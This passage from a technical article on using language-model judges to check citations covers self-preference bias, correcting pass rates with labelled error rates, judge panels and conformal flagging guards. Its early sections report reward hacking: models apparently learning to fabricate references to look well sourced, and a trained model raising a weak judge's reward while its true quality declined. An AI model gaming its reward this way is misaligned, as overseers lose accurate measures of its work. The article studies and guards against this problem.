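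This fits the idea that the models learned to invent references because they were rewarded for looking well sourced, but Naboulsi calls it unproven. Contrary to the study's prediction, fabrication didn't rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and the models may instead have learned to follow requests for citations. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

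Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment, though not on citations, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, and a judge decided which items on a list of criteria each answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different developers then graded the same answers.

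With the weak judge, the reward kept rising but the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that this judge had only just started to mark as met, from 39% early in training to 65% later on. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel consists of models, so it could share some errors with the judges, but a separate medical benchmark showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

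The judges made mistakes that also occur in grading citations. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed things the answers hadn't stated, or gave credit to answers that only matched the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A stronger citation judge may therefore reward the same kinds of bad citations as a weaker one, but less often.

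### When a weaker judge is good enough

A judge can be useful in training without being very accurate. *DR Tulu* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, the model that the research agent started from, replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the writer of the criteria. After 1,000 training steps, the agent's average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models were used. On the benchmark where citation quality counts most, the two versions scored almost the same, at 85.3 and 85.8, up from 72.3.

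A model can improve with its own starting version as the judge, but the improvement was measured by benchmark scores, not human verdicts on citations. *DR Tulu* also found that continuing a run with or without the citation reward gave similar results, so the test is better evidence about judging general criteria than about judging citations.

The arithmetic explains why a noisy judge can work. If its errors are random, and passes and failures earn +1 and −1, a good citation earns more than a bad one by an average of

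2 × (1 − a − r),

where a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. With a perfect judge the difference is 2. With a = 30% and r = 20% it is 1, so the signal is half as strong but still points the right way. More training examples can make up for that. If a and r add up to more than 100%, the judge rewards bad citations more than good ones.

The same condition has to hold for each kind of citation the generator can learn to write, not only on average. In the example with four kinds of claim, the judge passes 80% of overstated claims but only 40% of supported claims that need inference, so the reward favors overstated claims over these supported ones. This happens even though the judge's overall error rates look safe at the start, with 33% false acceptance and 21% false rejection. A judge that shares the generator's misreadings is likely to have this problem.

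When training stops also matters. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even the weak judge produced real gains at first. But its own scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so someone watching only those scores could not have known that the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

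## Ways to make the verdict less dependent on the generator

Some remedies only remove signs of who wrote a claim, while others replace the judge or measure its errors against human labels. The first kind leaves the judge with the same knowledge and ways of interpreting text as the generator, so it can do little about misreadings that both share. Most of the tests again used tasks other than citation checking.

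### Hiding or disguising the author

The simplest step is to leave the author's identity out of the judge's prompt. Chae and colleagues found that labeling work as "own" or "other" shifted scores regardless of who had made the selection, so omitting these labels removes that effect. The wording of a claim can still influence the judge.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by disguising the judge's own wording. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and give a short reason for each answer. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was right. For some comparisons, a separate model first replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms. Human raters found the edited reasons as good as the originals.

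This table covers the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, and shows how often four of the judges picked the right answer instead:

| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The disguise helped by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. It can also make a judge vote less often for its own answers when they are right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with changes between −2.8 and +5.4 points.

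Disguising the source of the answers more fully made judges pick their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with, and rewording can't hide which answer that is.

Some of these judges may have had no self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three of them on the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B picked other models' wrong answers more often than their own. Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, but this accounted for only 6.5 points of the 35.3% raw rate.

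Rewording is also riskier for citations than for quiz answers, because a small edit can change the claim's meaning. If a rewrite turns "linked to fewer deaths" into "responsible for fewer deaths", the cited source no longer supports the claim.

### Changing how the judge reaches its verdict

Developers often ask a judge to reason before it gives a verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on 400 pairs of chat answers that people had already compared. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 7.3 points, or by 11.5 points when the prompt also listed scoring criteria and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The combined method also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

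A judge can agree more closely with people without showing less self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step, self-preference fell in some cases but rose for Qwen models and on exam questions. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning first sometimes raised self-preference slightly. If a judge already favors a wrong answer, its reasoning can end up supporting that answer.

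To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues have the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The judge must pick a winner on each, and the answer that wins at least three of the five is preferred overall. Making five specific choices is meant to leave the judge less easily swayed by a familiar style than forming one general impression. They tested the method on four models with strong self-preference, using pairs of answers of about equal quality, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

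Most of that fall came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. For the average to be 31.5%, bias in the other three models must have fallen by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the average was calculated.

A citation judge could use the same idea by checking each fact in a claim separately, but it would have to accept the claim only if the source supports every fact. A majority vote would pass a sentence with four supported facts and one contradicted fact, even though that sentence fails the AIS standard. MirageCheck goes further by hiding the original answer while the model records the evidence.

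### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared several degrees of separation in one experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the errors they could find, under ten sets of conditions and in 900 sessions. Here are six of the conditions, scored by F1 on the planted errors:

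| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |

Reviewing in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a first review in the same conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the reviewer in the fresh session saw neither the earlier conversation nor the original request.

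The same-model results come from 360 reviews reported earlier in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). The first version found a clear advantage for a fresh session. Song withdrew that finding in the second version because the advantage appeared only in the first of three runs and the records of another run could not be verified. The fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same conversation remained.

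No outside model on its own was significantly better than the fresh session, but the outside models found some errors that the fresh session missed. In the first run, the fresh session found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 of the 150, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions with the original model together found 64, or 42.7%.

Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from its independence. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors, while two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. That difference is too small to rule out chance. The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would together have found about 64% of the errors:

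56/150 + 64/150 − (56/150 × 64/150) ≈ 0.64.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for other reasons. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly using Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of the same model's correct findings.

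The reviewers also had no cited sources to check. The tutorials are probably closer to cited answers than the programs are, and on them the outside model, GPT-5.4, scored 41% and the fresh session 25%. On programs, the fresh session led by 41% to 30%. In a small test on 12 news articles, with three reviews each, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors and the original model found 56%. Combining all six reviews raised the share of errors found to 86%, though part of the increase comes from having twice as many reviews.

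A different model has its own gaps in knowledge. In a keyword count, 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms were linked to such gaps, mostly because a reviewer said that one of the generator's tools or features didn't exist. A citation judge that relied on memory could likewise reject a good citation because the source describes something newer than the judge's training data.

### Panels from several developers

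Using several judges limits the influence of any one of them. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each accepts 30% of bad citations from unrelated models. One of them accepts 50% of the bad citations from its own model. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 30% of that model's bad citations and 22% of those from unrelated models. Self-preference then creates a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 if that judge decided alone.

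Mahbub and Feng recommend leaving the judged model off the panel, which would remove the rest of this gap. On a leaderboard, however, different panels would then score different systems. Judges often differ more in strictness than in self-preference, as the three FACTS judges did, so this could make the comparison less fair overall.

The choice of judges can matter more than their number. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, but the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the same formula, three judges with an average correlation of 0.16 would be worth 2.3 votes, while three with an average of 0.60 would be worth only 1.4. A small panel whose errors are weakly correlated could therefore be as useful as all nine. A developer needs human labels to find such a panel, because agreement between judges doesn't show whether they are right.

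Goo and colleagues make the more basic objection that averaging judges with arbitrary cutoffs produces another arbitrary cutoff. The judges in their study that rejected the most good SciFact pairs were GPT-4o (54%), RAGAS (70%) and DeBERTa-NLI (75%). If those errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would still reject 74% of good pairs. Adding judges also can't settle whether 3% or 18% of the citations in that study were unsupported, which requires a comparison with human labels.

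### Getting labels that don't copy the judge

Human labels are an independent standard only if people form their own view. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who see a model's verdict first tend to approve it, especially under time pressure. At TREC, assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its label.

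When labellers see the judge's verdicts and wrongly agree with them, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose a judge passes 9 of 20 bad citations, a false acceptance rate of 45%. If the labellers wrongly mark 4 of those 9 as supported, the data will contain 16 citations labelled bad, of which the judge passed 5, and the measured rate will fall to 31%.

Dietz proposes that people write down what a good answer must contain, and that a model then only searches answers for those points. For citations, a labeller could mark the words in the source that support the claim before seeing any verdict. Dietz has built a prototype for grading answers but has not measured its effect. People who label without a model's help also get tired and change their standards as they go.

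### Correcting the pass rate

With good labels, a developer can estimate the true share of supported citations from the judge's pass rate. The formula is the one used earlier to compare published rates:

s = (p − a) / (1 − a − r),

where p is the observed pass rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

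If the judge treats its own model differently, a and r have to come from labelled citations by each generator. In this invented example, the judge passes more of its own model's citations, but also accepts many more of the bad ones:

| | Judge's own model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 76% |
| False acceptance rate | 45% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 8% | 10% |
| Corrected, using each generator's error rates | 74% | 78% |
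| Corrected, using the average error rates | 80% | 73% |

For the judge's own model, the correction is (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45 − 0.08) = 0.35 / 0.47, or 74%, so the unrelated model cites better. Using the average error rates of 35% and 9% for both models is worse than no correction, because it widens the false lead of the judge's own model from 4 points to 7.

The same problem arises when a system changes over time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses the practice of measuring a judge's error rates on one version of a system and using them to correct the next version's score. If the two versions are about equally good, any change in the judge's error rates between them causes most of the error in the comparison. Even if those rates stay the same, the correction makes the comparison noisier.

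*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends a check before using one set of error rates for two models. The check compares the two models' values of 1 − a − r, which measures how well the judge separates good citations from bad, and treats a clear difference as a warning. In the example, the values are 0.47 and 0.65, so the check would give a warning. But it can miss a judge that is simply more lenient toward its own model. For example, a judge might have a = 40% and r = 5% for its own model, and a = 30% and r = 15% for another. Both give 0.55, but if 80% of each model's citations are supported, the judge will pass 84% of its own model's citations and 74% of the other's. Comparing a and r separately would reveal this.

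The correction also needs many labelled bad citations. If the 45% in the example came from 50 of them, its margin of error would be about 14 points, and the corrected share could be from 64% to 80%. With 400, the range would be 71% to 77%. If a quarter of the citations are bad, finding 400 bad ones means labelling about 1,600.

Weak judges make this worse because the formula divides by 1 − a − r, which is smaller for weaker judges. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a value around 0.44 turns small measurement errors into large ones. At that value, a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 2.3-point error in the result.

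*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how far the correction can go wrong. The study tested whether films, businesses and products that models recommended were in a catalogue. For films, the false acceptance rate was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The judge and one of the four generators came from the same developer. On the hardest catalogue, the judge seemed stricter with that generator, but this estimate came from only 14 items. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict.

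The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It wrongly matched 3.2% of pairs that made different criticisms and missed 12.9% of real matches. With those error rates, the formula leaves an observed match rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%. The lower rate changes more because even a few false matches can make up much of the total when real matches are rare.

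The correction doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same mix of good and bad citations as the set being scored. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of good examples in the labelled sample from 30% to 70%, and the corrected results stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. A method that converted the judge's scores directly into expected quality was off by up to 14 points. But labelling only the citations that the judge rejects would distort both error rates, and so would labelling examples that are much easier than the citations being scored.

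*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that combine uncertainty from the scored answers and the labelled sample. If an interval leaves out the labelled sample's uncertainty, it can look narrow just because the judge graded many answers.

### A guard for individual citations

A corrected pass rate doesn't identify which citations are bad. Goo and colleagues built a guard that flags individual citations for human review and is designed to catch a chosen share of the bad ones. It uses conformal prediction and needs a judge that scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim.

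1. People label a set of citations, and the judge scores the n that they found unsupported.
2. The developer chooses α, the share of bad citations that may go unflagged.
3. The cutoff τ is the kth lowest of the n scores, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. The guard flags every new citation that scores τ or less.

With 99 labelled bad citations and α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th lowest score.

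Suppose we add a new bad citation to the 99 and sort all 100 by score. If the new one is the same kind of citation as the others, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. In 90 of them, its score is at or below the cutoff, so the guard has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This proof doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, but with a poor judge, the cutoff will be higher and people will have to review more good citations.

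The 90% is an average over possible labelled sets, so a cutoff from one set may catch somewhat less. The n + 1 in the formula matters most for small sets. With 25 labelled bad citations, a simple cutoff at the 90th percentile caught 85% of new bad citations, while the guard's cutoff caught 92%.

The proof holds only if new bad citations are like the labelled ones. The unsupported SciFact pairs were not, so the catch rate fell from 90% to 37%. The judge gave the easy examples used to set the cutoff an average score of 0.20 but gave the SciFact pairs an average of 0.50, so many of them scored above the cutoff. Even with a target of 98%, the guard caught only 61% of them.

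Resetting the cutoff with harder examples restores the guarantee but creates more work for reviewers. With the original cutoff, the guard flagged only 3% of OpenScholar's cited sentences and 6% of those from PaperQA2, another system for answering scientific questions, but it also missed most of the harder cases. A guard that caught 90% of realistic errors would probably flag considerably more sentences.

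Self-preference could break the guarantee in the same way. If a judge gives higher scores to bad citations from its own model, a cutoff based on other models' bad citations will let too many of its own model's through. The labelled set should therefore contain bad citations from the generator that the guard will check. It also needs updating if developers train the generator on the judge's scores. Goo and colleagues had no human labels for their generators' own citations, so they couldn't test how the catch rate varied between generators.

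### Finding a better source

Before flagging a citation, the guard searches the generator's other sources for one that supports the claim. In one case, the generator claimed that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage only mentioned that word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, are trained on sensitive data. A keyword search found a passage about an attack that measures such leaks. The judge confirmed that this passage supported the claim, and the guard cited it instead.

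Goo and colleagues tested this search on 1,375 questions for which people had labelled a supporting passage. They asked the four generators to re-cite their own claims, and compared them with the BM25 keyword formula and the guard's judge:

| Method | Share with the labelled passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.69 |
| The guard's judge | 0.58 |
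| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.51 |
| Random choice | 0.03 |

Generators had no consistent advantage in finding the right source. Plain word matching (BM25) beat both Qwen models and came close to the Gemma models. The Gemma models' lead came from answers that shared few words with the right passage. In the quarter of answers with the least overlap, BM25 was right 31% of the time and Gemma 53%.

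Repairing a citation with a keyword search such as BM25 also keeps the generator's misreading of a source from influencing the choice of a new one. But BM25 can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it in similar words, so a judge still has to check the result. If that judge shares the generator's misreading, it may approve a bad replacement. In the systems Goo and colleagues examined, the search could seldom help, because most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage among the sources.

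### What an evaluation should report

A reader can't interpret a citation score without knowing how it was produced. The report should name the judge's exact version and give its full prompt, including whether partial support counts as a pass and how much of each source the judge was given. It should also explain how the judge is related to each generator. Saying that they come from different developers isn't enough if one model was trained on the other's answers or verdicts, or if the judge was used to filter or train the system it is scoring.

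Reports should give error rates separately for each generator, with the numbers of supported and unsupported citations used to calculate them, and state whether the labellers could see the judge's verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected, whether models share one set of error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence intervals include. It also warns that when two systems are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

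In the earlier example, the report might state that the judge passed 80% of its own model's citations. It might add that people labelled some of these citations without seeing the verdicts, and that the judge accepted 45% of the 400 they found unsupported and rejected 8% of the 1,200 they found supported. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate that 74% of the model's citations were supported. With the same details for the unrelated model, a reader could see that the judge's 4-point preference for its own model came from accepting more of that model's unsupported citations.
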